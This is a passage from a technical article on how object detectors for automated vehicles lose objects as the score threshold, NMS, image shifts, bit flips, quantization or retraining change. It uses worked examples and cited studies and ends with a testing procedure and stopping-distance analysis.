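| Car | Score | Limit of 0.50 | Limit of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.90 | Keep | Keep |
| Second | 0.80 | Delete | Keep |
| Third | 0.70 | Keep | Delete |

At the higher limit, the detector keeps the second car's box, which then removes the third car's box. The detector finds two of the three cars at both limits, so recall stays at 2/3, but it misses a different car at each.

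The confidence threshold t cannot cause such a swap. NMS processes boxes from the highest score down, so a box with a score below t could never have deleted a box with a higher score. Raising t can therefore only remove boxes from NMS's output. The Intel Labs sweep varied only t, so the truck disappeared because its score was below t.

Overlap between real vehicles is mainly a problem in camera images. Two vehicles cannot occupy the same patch of road, so accurate lidar boxes should barely overlap when viewed from above. A strict NMS limit is therefore less risky for these boxes than for boxes in camera images.

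Gilg and colleagues also tested Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It multiplies the lower score by e^(−IoU²/σ), where σ is another setting. With σ = 0.2, the best value in their test, an IoU of 0.52 gives a factor of 0.26, which would reduce the second car's score from 0.80 to 0.21. The score no longer changes suddenly at a particular overlap, but a score threshold of 0.4 would still discard the car.

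### Detectors built without NMS

Detection transformers, or DETRs, learn during training to avoid duplicate detections. A DETR produces a fixed number of predictions, often several hundred. For each training image, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one prediction and treats the rest as background. Training then penalizes the network if a second prediction for the same object has a high score.

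Park and colleagues found that, as a result, one prediction per object has a well-calibrated score and the rest have scores near zero, even when their boxes fit the object closely. These detectors don't remove boxes for overlapping, so two cars whose boxes have an IoU of 0.52 can both stay on the list. Adding NMS improves such detectors little. When Gilg and colleagues applied it to three networks designed to work without it, mean AP rose by less than 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

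The score threshold remains, and its value varies in practice. According to Park and colleagues, the official DETR demonstration uses 0.7, while many calibration studies use 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 suits some DETR variants but may not suit others, such as UP-DETR. Of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, UP-DETR had the largest gap between score and IoU.

Some variants instead keep a fixed number of predictions, such as the 100 highest-scoring out of 300. This is also a hard cutoff, because the detector discards the 101st prediction even if it scores only slightly lower than the 100th. A prominent object, such as a truck directly ahead, would rarely rank that low.

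Huseljic and colleagues observed that DETR's scores lie mostly near 0 and 1, so fewer objects should be close to a threshold in the middle. The exceptions tend to occur in difficult images, where, according to Park and colleagues, the best prediction for an object gets a lower score while the scores of its duplicates stay level or rise slightly. A truck could then score 0.45 and disappear at t = 0.5. Lowering t far enough to be sure of keeping the truck might also admit several duplicates, because DETR has no NMS step to remove them.

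## How is the sensitivity measured?

Average precision (AP) cannot measure this sensitivity, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and a vehicle uses only one. A useful measure has to show how the detector behaves near the chosen threshold t.

### Why average precision is not enough

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that every score can change without affecting AP, as long as the order stays the same. Two detectors with the same AP can therefore react very differently to a change in t. In this constructed example, both detectors find the same five objects and produce the same two false boxes, in the same order.

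| What is really there | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Cyclist | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Van | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Truck | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Pedestrian | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.08 |

If the boxes count as one class, both detectors have an AP of 0.93. At t = 0.4 they also have the same recall (1) and precision (5/6), so testing only at that threshold would not distinguish them either. Raising t to 0.5 doesn't change detector A's output, but detector B then misses the van, the truck and the pedestrian, and its recall falls to 2/5.

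AP does not help with choosing the threshold t either. Discarding boxes can only reduce the area under the precision-recall curve, so AP is highest with no threshold. According to *Confidence Score* (Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues, 2021), most networks use a low threshold on benchmarks because the standard measures don't penalise a large number of false alarms.

*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) shows that a detector with a high average precision (AP), the area under its precision-recall curve, can still produce many false alarms at a given threshold. At t = 0.05, the small Ultralytics model YOLO11n found 1,465 of 1,511 apples and produced 920 false alarms. Another detector found one more apple but produced 5,061 false alarms, even though its AP was 0.950 out of a possible 1. YOLO11n had the highest AP but not the best F1 at that threshold.

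Small differences in AP can come from the evaluation software. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) reports AP values of 77.3 and 80.0 for the same RetinaNet model from two common programs, which calculate the area under the curve differently.

### An error that depends on the threshold

As an alternative, Oksuz and colleagues proposed the Localisation Recall Precision (LRP) error, which applies to a single value of t:

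LRP = [Σ (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN)

The sum covers all correct detections, and τ is the IoU at which a box starts to count as correct, normally 0.5. A perfectly placed box adds nothing to the error, and one that barely counts as correct adds almost 1. Each miss or false alarm adds 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

Suppose every correct box in the example has an IoU of 0.8, so each adds 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. At t = 0.4, detector B has five correct boxes and one false alarm, which gives (5 × 0.4 + 1) / 6 = 0.50. At t = 0.5, it has two correct boxes and three misses, which gives (2 × 0.4 + 3) / 5 = 0.76. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives a curve for each detector.

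| t | LRP error of detector A | LRP error of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The steeper the curve, the more a small change in the threshold t can raise the error. The lowest point of the curve is called the optimal LRP error, and researchers often report only that number. It is 0.50 for both detectors here, so, like AP, it doesn't show the difference between them.

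Real detectors can differ in the same way. On people in COCO photographs, a detector trained with aLRP Loss had an AP of 57.7 and Cascade R-CNN had 57.8. Both had an optimal LRP error of 52.1 per cent. But Oksuz and colleagues describe Cascade R-CNN's curve as relatively flat, whereas the aLRP Loss detector's error rose quickly on either side of its best threshold.

The detector ATSS was even more sensitive to the threshold t. Its error grew markedly above t = 0.50, and it made no correct detections above t = 0.75. If an engineer replaced Cascade R-CNN with ATSS and kept a high threshold, the system could miss every object.

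The best threshold t also varied between classes, especially for RetinaNet. In LVIS, it was 0 for about 70 per cent of the rare classes, which tend to get lower scores. Part of that figure may be an artefact, because if a network never finds any object of a class, the LRP error for that class is 1 at every threshold, and a search for the minimum can return a threshold of 0.

Using a separate threshold for each class can improve detection. When the researchers gave a video detector boxes filtered this way, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was up to about 9 points higher than with a single threshold for all classes. But a vehicle with ten object classes would then have ten values of t, and each would need its own sensitivity test. For rare classes, the test data may contain too few objects to set the threshold reliably.

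Like F1, the LRP error counts a miss the same as a false alarm, which is a weakness for safety work. Oksuz and colleagues allow the two to be weighted differently. If each miss counts nine times, detector B's error at t = 0.5 rises from 0.76 to 0.96. Its error at t = 0.4 stays at 0.50, because it misses nothing there.

Another option is F2, a variant of F1 in which a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents at beaches, uses it to choose a separate threshold for each trained model. For the Intel Labs sweep, F2 works out to 0.988 at t = 0.3 and 0.976 at t = 0.5. This drop of about 0.012 is roughly four times the drop in F1, so the loss of objects is easier to see in F2. Among the thresholds tested, both measures are highest at t = 0.3.

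The detectors with steep LRP curves date from 2020 or earlier, so their curves are weak evidence about current models. Results for newer designs are mostly about which threshold is best, and they don't show whether newer detectors have flatter curves. For UP-DETR, for example, Park and colleagues found the best calibration at a threshold t above 0.5. *From Pixels to Concepts* chose its thresholds on LVIS and then kept them for a different test set, where other values might have been better.

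### The highest threshold that keeps every nearby pedestrian

The LRP error weights a pedestrian in front of the car the same as one at the far end of the street. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* proposes an upper limit on t that depends only on pedestrians in the foreground. The paper was presented at a workshop in July 2022, and a copy appeared online in 2025.

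A pedestrian counts as foreground if they are mostly visible and at least 190 pixels tall in the image. A pedestrian of that height is about 22 metres away, which is the calculated distance an automated emergency brake needs at 30 km/h on a slippery road. Measures that also account for other speeds and the object's movement are part of the analysis of danger. Of the 2,549 annotated pedestrians in the validation images, 348 were in the foreground.

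The upper bound is the highest threshold t at which the detector misses the fewest of the 348 people in the foreground. If the detector can find all 348, the upper bound is the lowest score it gives any of them, and a lower t adds false alarms without finding any more of them.

The researchers trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. Training runs of the same design differed only in their random starting values, yet their upper bounds varied greatly, so retraining a network on the same data can shift its bound. The bound was 0.08 for one detector and 0.24 for another of a different design. With a default such as 0.25, either detector would therefore have missed at least one nearby pedestrian.

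Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at t = 0.01, the lowest threshold in the study. The highest miss rate at that threshold was 0.29 per cent, or one person out of 348.

Such low thresholds cause false alarms. The researchers counted only ghost detections, their term for boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. They left out badly sized or misplaced boxes around real people, because these disturb a vehicle less. The best of the 44 detectors produced 0.48 ghost detections per image at its upper bound. At ten images a second, that would be almost five a second before a tracker removes the short-lived ones.

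This detector's network design had the worst average result of the four on the usual benchmark, which averages the miss rate over nine points, from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. The detectors' results were similar in the middle of that range and differed most at the ends, so the average gave little weight to the low thresholds needed to find everyone nearby.

If the threshold is set at the upper bound, the lowest-scoring pedestrian has a score margin of zero, so the slightest drop in that score turns a detection into a miss.

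### Moving the image by one pixel

A detector's scores can drop when the scene has barely changed. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested how detectors respond when an image shifts by one pixel. Ideally, the bounding boxes would also shift by one pixel and keep the same scores.

Researchers at the mapping company TomTom placed each of the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set on a slightly larger black background in four positions: the original, one pixel across, one pixel down, and one pixel both across and down. No part of any image was cut off, so all four versions contained the same information.

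They then looked for the combinations of positions with the highest and lowest AP. AP is calculated by ranking the boxes from all the images together, so the best position for one image depends on the positions chosen for the others. With four positions for each of 5,000 images, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 combinations, far too many to test.

Manfredi and Wang used a greedy search instead. It starts with every image in its original position, tries all four positions for the first image, and keeps the one that gives the highest AP for the whole set. It then repeats this for each of the other images in turn. To find the low end, the search keeps the position that gives the lowest AP at each step. One pass takes about 20,000 AP calculations, and further passes changed the final gap by less than 1 per cent.

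The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Original images | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gaps are as large as the differences between the detectors. They overstate what a driver would experience, because a moving camera will not be in the worst position for every image. Compared with the original images, the worst case lowered AP by 2.8 to 3.8 points. AP also doesn't show which objects were affected, but the pictured examples do. At t = 0.4, a shift of at most one pixel changed which boxes RetinaNet kept, and in one image the label on an elephant changed to cow.

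For RetinaNet on a random sample of 100 images, the gap grew from 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 points for shifts of up to 15 pixels. Part of this growth comes from the larger search, which covered 256 positions per image instead of four.

One cause is that detectors reduce an image's resolution as they process it, so an object's position relative to the coarser grid affects the result. Slightly blurring the network's internal patterns before each reduction narrowed Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Running CenterNet on all four versions and merging the boxes raised its AP from 53.0 to 55.2 but took four times the computation. None of the remedies removed the effect.

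The design of transformers, the network type behind many newer vision systems, doesn't prevent sensitivity to small image shifts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that these networks cut an image into fixed patches, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested which stored image two widely used networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, matched most closely to a photograph. One-pixel shifts changed the match, even though the main object remained clearly visible. Neither network is a detector, so the size of the effect on current detectors remains uncertain.

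*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measures the stability of three-dimensional detectors on real driving sequences. Its Stability Index measures how steady an object's confidence score, position, size and heading remain over time, which Wang, Meng and colleagues argue mean AP cannot capture. Real sequences are closer to what a vehicle encounters than artificial shifts are, though a real object also changes its distance and angle between two scans.

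### One margin, two kinds of disturbance

A shift of the image and a change in the threshold both affect an object through its score margin m. If the score changes by Δs and the threshold by Δt, the new margin is

m + Δs − Δt

so two small disturbances can add up. A truck with a score of 0.42 at t = 0.40 disappears if t rises and its score falls by only 0.015 each.

The two tests are still not interchangeable, because raising t lowers every object's margin by the same amount, while a shifted image may lower one object's score and raise another's. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) shows this by plotting a detector's output for many positions of the same object. In one example, a small shift changed which of three boxes had the highest confidence. Such a change can also affect which boxes NMS deletes.

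A threshold sweep measures the margin between each object's confidence score and the detection threshold, and a shift test measures how much that score changes when the image is shifted slightly. A margin of 0.05 is adequate if the score varies by 0.02 between shifted images, but not if it varies by 0.10.

Manfredi and Wang note that a tester could measure this variation for each annotated object. They chose average precision (AP) because it also reflects false alarms and badly placed boxes. For a vehicle, the per-object figures are more useful because a tester can use them to identify a truck that the detector is close to missing.

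### A procedure for testers

None of the studies above sets out a complete procedure for a practical test, so the following steps combine parts from them.

1. Fix the network's weights, the NMS limit and the rule for matching boxes to objects. Mark the safety-relevant objects in the test data before running the detector, so that its output cannot influence the selection.
2. Run the detector once with a very low threshold, such as 0.01, and save all the boxes. Raising t only removes boxes, so the rest of the sweep needs no further runs.
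3. Record the score margin of each safety-relevant object at the planned t. List objects without any matching box separately.
4. Move t in steps of 0.01, from 0.1 below the planned value to 0.1 above it. At each step, record the safety-relevant objects lost and the false alarms that remain.
5. Repeat the run on images shifted by one pixel, or on lidar scans with a similarly small displacement, and record each object's lowest score.
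6. Report the smallest margins together with the scenes they come from, the number of objects lost per 0.01, and the objects that fall below t in at least one shifted version.

For the two constructed detectors at t = 0.4, the smallest margin is 0.40 for A and 0.02 for B. Detector B loses the pedestrian when t reaches 0.43, the truck at 0.45 and the van at 0.49. Detector A loses no objects in the sweep.

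The published Intel Labs counts allow only a coarse version of step 4.

| Increase in t | Objects lost | Average loss per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | 14 | 1.4 |
| From 0.3 to 0.5 | 56 | 2.8 |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | 452 | 15.1 |

On average, the detector loses about five times as many objects per 0.01 increase in t above 0.5 as it does between 0.3 and 0.5. Finer steps would show whether the 56 objects in the middle range were lost evenly, and a list of margins would show which of them was the truck.

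Margins from different detectors are hard to compare, because a difference of 0.01 can be large on one detector's score scale and trivial on another's. Counting the objects whose scores fall below t in a shifted image avoids this problem, because rescaling the scores and t together does not change the count.

The smallest margin also depends on the size of the test set, since a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually low score. A fair comparison of two detectors therefore needs the same test data. Reporting the lowest 1 per cent of margins also helps, because a single mislabelled object can determine the minimum. Consecutive frames of the same vehicle should count as one encounter, with a note of how many frames in a row fell below t, because missing a truck for a full second is more serious than missing it in one scan.

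## Do small changes to the network's weights have the same effect?

A small change to a single weight rarely removes an object from a detector's output. Small changes to all the weights can, because they can push the object's confidence score below the fixed threshold. The weights can change after testing if a memory fault flips a stored bit, or if engineers round them to suit an in-car chip or retrain the network for an update.

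### Memory faults

Cosmic radiation or a leaking current can flip a bit in a computer's memory. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) simulated such faults in the detectors YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, using images from COCO, KITTI and Lyft. The study flipped one random bit at a time, either in a weight or in an intermediate value that the network calculates on the way to its output, and compared the resulting boxes with those from a fault-free run on the same image.

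Their measure counts images instead of objects:

silent corruption rate = images in which a fault changes the number of misses or false alarms / all images processed with a fault

Faults that produce infinite or undefined numbers don't count as silent, because software can detect them. The measure can overlook some losses. If a fault makes the detector miss a truck but also find a parked car it had missed before, the number of misses stays the same.

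Depending on the detector and dataset, a flipped bit silently corrupted 0.4 to 1.8 per cent of images when it was in an intermediate value and 1.5 to 4.2 per cent when it was in a weight. These rates assume that a flip has already happened, so they are not the chance of a failure per hour of driving.

When a fault did corrupt an image, the detectors often lost a large share of their correct detections. The table shows the average share lost in corrupted images.

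| Detector and images | Fault in an intermediate value | Fault in a weight |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 42% | 23% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 41% | 22% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 47% | 21% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 16% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 25% | 10% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 33% | 30% |

Bit flips in the most harmful positions removed up to about 90 per cent of the correct detections in an image. Faults also created phantom boxes. After a fault in an intermediate value, YOLOv3 produced an average of 333 extra false alarms per corrupted image on COCO. Raising the score threshold t would not have removed most of them, because the average score in those images was 0.99.

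Faster R-CNN gained no false alarms on average, and its average precision (AP) hardly reflected the objects it lost. On KITTI, faults in intermediate values changed its AP by less than 0.1 per cent, although 0.7 per cent of the images lost an average of a third of their correct detections.

A permanent fault, such as a bit stuck at 1, can affect one image after another. Qutub and colleagues tested 1,000 such faults in YOLOv3's weights and 1,000 in its intermediate values on a Lyft sequence of 126 images. They counted an error as persistent if it stayed in roughly the same place for at least 10 of 15 consecutive images, or half a second of video. About 3 per cent of the faults in weights and 1.8 per cent of those in intermediate values caused persistent phantom objects.

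Persistent misses were much rarer. In the worst case, the detector lost about 64 per cent of its correct detections across the sequence, according to the paper's abstract. The conclusion gives the loss as 63 per cent of the area that the correct detections covered.

### Why one bit can be a huge change

The networks in this study stored each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

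(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The effect of flipping a bit in a weight depends on which bit it is. A weight of 0.5 is stored with an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.

| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
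| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Most trained weights are close to zero, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 produces an enormous number that overwhelms the other values in the calculation. Almost all the severe weight faults came from this bit.

Faults in the fraction bits had no relevant effect, even though a flip in the highest of these bits can change a weight by up to half its value. The tested detectors therefore tolerate a moderate error in one weight, but they may not tolerate small errors in all of their millions of weights, because those errors can add up. A tiny change could also make a detector miss an object whose score is almost exactly t, and random flips on 1,000 images would rarely reveal such a case.

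Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a block of data, but not two. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) therefore tests double flips in stored weights, where a fault persists over many frames.

Software can catch some of the remaining faults. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) recorded the normal range of values inside a detection transformer and set any value outside it to zero. For the detector DINO-DETR, this reduced the share of images with faulty detections to nearly zero for faults in intermediate values and to under about 3 per cent for weight faults. A range check catches enormous values, but it would miss small errors from rounding or retraining.

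### Rounding the whole network to 8 bits

Engineers often convert a trained network from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers to save memory and computing time. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so rounding moves each weight by up to 0.002. The conversion usually also rounds the intermediate values, whose ranges engineers set by running the network on sample images.

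*AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) reports error counts before and after such a conversion for YOLOX-S, a detector that finds ships in satellite images. At t = 0.30, misses rose from 267 to 394 out of 1,649 annotated boxes, while false alarms fell from 236 to 198. The converted detector must have missed at least 127 boxes that the original had found, and possibly more, because any newly found ships would offset further losses in the total.

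Three quarters of the ships that both versions found had lower scores after conversion, so conversion had an effect similar to raising t. Lowering t to 0.10 reduced the converted detector's miss rate from 24 to 17 per cent, close to the original's 16 per cent at t = 0.30, but also produced more false alarms. Keeping the old threshold after conversion therefore changes the operating point, as it does after switching detectors.

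In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) converted two sizes of YOLOv8 and tested them on road scenes from BDD100K. The table compares the relative falls in AP and recall of their detectors with those of the ship detector.

| Detector and images | Fall in AP | Fall in recall |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-S, satellite images | 5% | 9% |
| YOLOv8-S, road scenes | 6% | 12% |
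| YOLOv8-L, road scenes | 23% | 25% |

For the two smaller networks, recall fell about twice as much as AP. Karjol and Hanna do not report the threshold t they used to calculate recall, so a different choice of t could explain part of the fall on road scenes. They suggest that the larger network's performance fell more because its weights cover a wider range, which makes the rounding coarser. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested YOLO networks from the smallest to the largest size, and mean AP fell by only about 3 to 7 per cent on clean images.

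None of these studies lists the road users that a detector found before conversion and missed afterwards, so it is unknown how often 8-bit conversion makes a detector miss a large vehicle nearby. Detection of small objects seems to worsen most. In *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026), converted detectors kept 86 to 90 per cent of their mean AP on COCO but lost more on drone images, especially for small objects.

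Conversion can also disable a detector completely. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that YOLO26n returned no detections for any image after the whole network was converted to 8 bits. The network puts box coordinates and confidence scores into the same output table, and the conversion applied one rounding step to both. If the coordinates go up to 640 pixels, that step is about 2.5, so every score between 0 and 1 rounds to 0. Leaving the detection head at 32 bits solved the problem.

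Kaur and colleagues also tried 16-bit numbers on another chip. Scores changed by no more than 0.001 and boxes by no more than one pixel, so the score changes could remove an object only if its score was within 0.001 of t.

The score margin explains why small errors usually do no harm. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared an image classifier's outputs before and after 8-bit conversion in 964,920 cases. No label changed when the gap between the top two classes was more than twice the largest error in that image's raw outputs. This must be true, because each output can move by at most that error. The median error was 0.0002 and the largest was 0.16. With errors of that size, a detector with t = 0.4 would keep an object that scores 0.45, because the object's raw output would have to fall by 0.20 for it to be dropped. Errors in converted detectors may be larger, as the ship results suggest.

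Careful conversion can leave the error counts nearly unchanged. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) simulated the rounding during training so the network could adapt to it. The classifiers then made almost the same number of correct decisions on the 8-bit chip. But when poorly set ranges cut off large values, accuracy fell from 94 to 75 per cent.

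### Moving the network to another chip

The same 8-bit file can give different results on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran an image classifier on several processors, using the same stored weights and rounding steps. Two processors with the same integer arithmetic routines gave the same label for all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965 images, because the routines rounded results differently. The 32-bit version gave identical labels on every pair tested.

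Accuracy stayed about the same because the number of images the network newly got wrong was about equal to the number it newly got right. Some vehicles use two different chips to check each other's results, and Shin warns that such chips could disagree even when neither has a fault.

The conversion software matters as well. Shin converted the first part of a DETR detector to 8 bits with a general-purpose tool, and mean AP fell by 37 per cent. A chip maker's tool converted slightly more of the same network with no measurable loss. The results probably differed because the tools set the ranges differently. The general-purpose tool used the largest value in the sample images, so one extreme image could make the rounding coarse for all the others.

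When another chip maker's software converted a classifier, it ignored the rounding steps stored in the classifier's file, and accuracy dropped from 75 to 0.5 per cent. The program still compiled and ran without any warning. Accuracy on the developer's own computer was still 75 per cent, so a test there would not have revealed the problem.

The software that runs a network can change its results even without 8-bit rounding. *A Framework for Benchmarking Real-Time Embedded Object Detection* (2023) found that detectors lost accuracy when converted to Nvidia's TensorRT software, even at 32 bits. In *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the same classifier was 76.6 per cent accurate in TensorRT and 72.0 per cent in ONNX Runtime, a widely used alternative. Neither study reports which objects or images changed from right to wrong.

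### Retraining for an update

Retraining can change the weights much more than rounding does, so even a better network can miss objects that the old one found. All 18 practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* (2023), a tool for evaluating machine-learning models, update their models. *Zeno* warns that an update can cause new failures while improving overall performance.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of test images that the old classifier labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The same idea works for detectors. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 objects, and the new one finds 25 that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one found. Recall rises from 95 to 96 per cent despite the 15 new misses.

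None of the studies discussed here reports this count for retrained road-scene detectors. The closest evidence comes from repeated training on the same data. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) trained a detector five times on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, with different random starting values. Mean AP was 51.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, but detectors with similar scores can miss different objects. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that retraining a classifier changed its predicted labels for some images, including ones it had previously labelled correctly.

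The balance between misses and false alarms can also shift between training runs at a fixed threshold. *TRUE-Colon* (2026) reports results for detectors of growths in bowel images, each trained three times. At a threshold of t = 0.20, the F1 of the detector RT-DETR had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across the three runs, while the standard deviation of its F2, which gives misses more weight, was 0.031. Similarly, in the driving study of foreground pedestrians, the highest threshold that kept every nearby person varied between training runs.

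A detector's boxes can change even without new training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) created variants of YOLOv3 by randomly disturbing the trained network, and kept those with nearly the same overall performance. The variants' boxes around people still differed in 30 to 50 per cent of the COCO images, though a difference doesn't necessarily mean that a variant missed a person.

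Updating a detector to recognize new kinds of object can also make it worse at detecting the original ones. Suppose engineers retrain a detector on images in which annotators marked only electric scooters. Any trucks in those images have no labels, so training treats them as background and lowers the scores the detector gives them. *Modeling Missing Annotations for Incremental Learning in Object Detection* (2022) describes this effect and changes the training to counter it. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) shows examples in which a detector updated with an earlier method missed parts of objects from its original classes.

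A tester can find such losses by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and listing every safety-relevant object that only the old version found. The tester can then check the new version's raw boxes to see whether a lower t would recover each object or the network no longer produces a usable box for it.

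## When does a missed detection endanger the vehicle?

A missed detection endangers the vehicle if it lasts until the car can no longer stop or steer around the object. The tests in which a truck and a bus disappeared used recorded data, so they do not show whether a moving car would have hit either vehicle.

### From a miss to a collision

The tracker is the first part of the software that can make up for a missed detection. If it is already following a truck, it can estimate where the truck should be in the next scan and keep tracking it for a while without a new detection. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter assumes a constant velocity,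 so its estimate becomes wrong if the truck brakes before it is detected again.

A tracker cannot fill in missed detections of a truck it has not yet confirmed, so each miss delays the truck's first appearance in the planner's input.

Prediction software then estimates where each object will go, and it needs several detections of an object to work out its speed and direction. The planner uses these estimates to choose a path. A miss has no effect at this stage if the object is not in the car's way, or if the car is already slowing for a red light.

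A car that starts braking late can still stop in time by braking harder, up to the limit of its tyres' grip. Once stopping in time requires all of that grip, any further delay leads to a collision unless the car can steer around the object or a backup system has already reacted.

Trackers do not compensate for every dangerous missed detection. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) searched a public driving dataset for encounters in which a car and a pedestrian could soon collide. In some of them, the detector RetinaNet failed to find the pedestrian, and passing its bounding boxes to a tracker did not solve the problem. Two networks with similar overall performance also differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios.

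### How many scans can a car afford to lose?

The distance a car needs to stop limits how long a miss can last. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate it as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction between the tyres and the road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 (dry asphalt), the car needs 13.9 + 13.3 = 27.2 metres to stop.

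Suppose the detector can first pick up a stationary truck at 36 metres, the length of the zone in the Intel Labs test. That is 8.8 metres more than the car needs to stop, and the car covers those 8.8 metres in 0.63 seconds. At ten scans a second, the car can still stop in time if the detector misses the truck in six scans in a row.

| Speed | Scans it can lose, dry road (f = 0.75) | Scans it can lose, wet road (f = 0.5) |
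|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 27 | 24 |
| 40 km/h | 14 | 10 |
| 50 km/h | 6 | 1 |
| 60 km/h | 0 | Already too late |

A tracker that reports an object only after three detections uses up another 0.2 seconds. That leaves four scans at 50 km/h on the dry road, and on the wet road the car can no longer stop in time even if the detector misses nothing.

Many detectors find a truck from much further away, which gives the car more time. But the formula assumes hard braking. Its friction of 0.75 implies a deceleration of about 7.2 metres per second squared, though Vassilev and colleagues call the result a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h would need 46 metres to stop.

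### Three hits in five frames

Suppose a tracker confirms an object if the detector finds it in at least three of five frames. The rule fails if the detector misses the object in three or more of them. If p is the chance of finding the object in any one frame, and the frames are independent of each other, the chance of failure is

10(1 − p)³p² + 5(1 − p)⁴p + (1 − p)⁵

If the detector finds the object in either all five frames or none, the rule does not help, and the chance of failure is 1 − p.

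| Chance of a hit in each frame | Rule fails, independent frames | Rule fails, frames fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 10% |

At 0.99, failing together makes a missed confirmation about 1,000 times as likely.

This can happen even if the frames do not always fail together. Suppose the detector always finds 98 per cent of trucks, but has only a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the others in any one frame. Its average recall is still 99 per cent. The confirmation rule fails half the time for the difficult trucks, so its overall failure rate is 1 per cent, the same as if all the frames failed together. Average recall is therefore a poor guide to how well a confirmation rule will work.

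A score just below the detection threshold t tends to produce repeated misses because consecutive scans of a truck are similar. At 50 km/h, the car moves only 1.4 metres between scans, so the truck's distance and angle hardly change. The trained network is also deterministic, so identical scans produce identical scores. If t = 0.40 and the truck's score stays within 0.01 of 0.38, the detector misses the truck in every scan until the view changes.

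The next example shows how a small change in t affects the confirmation rule. A truck's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.42 and the standard deviation in the first column, and are independent from scan to scan.

| Standard deviation of the score | Rule fails at t = 0.40 | Rule fails at t = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

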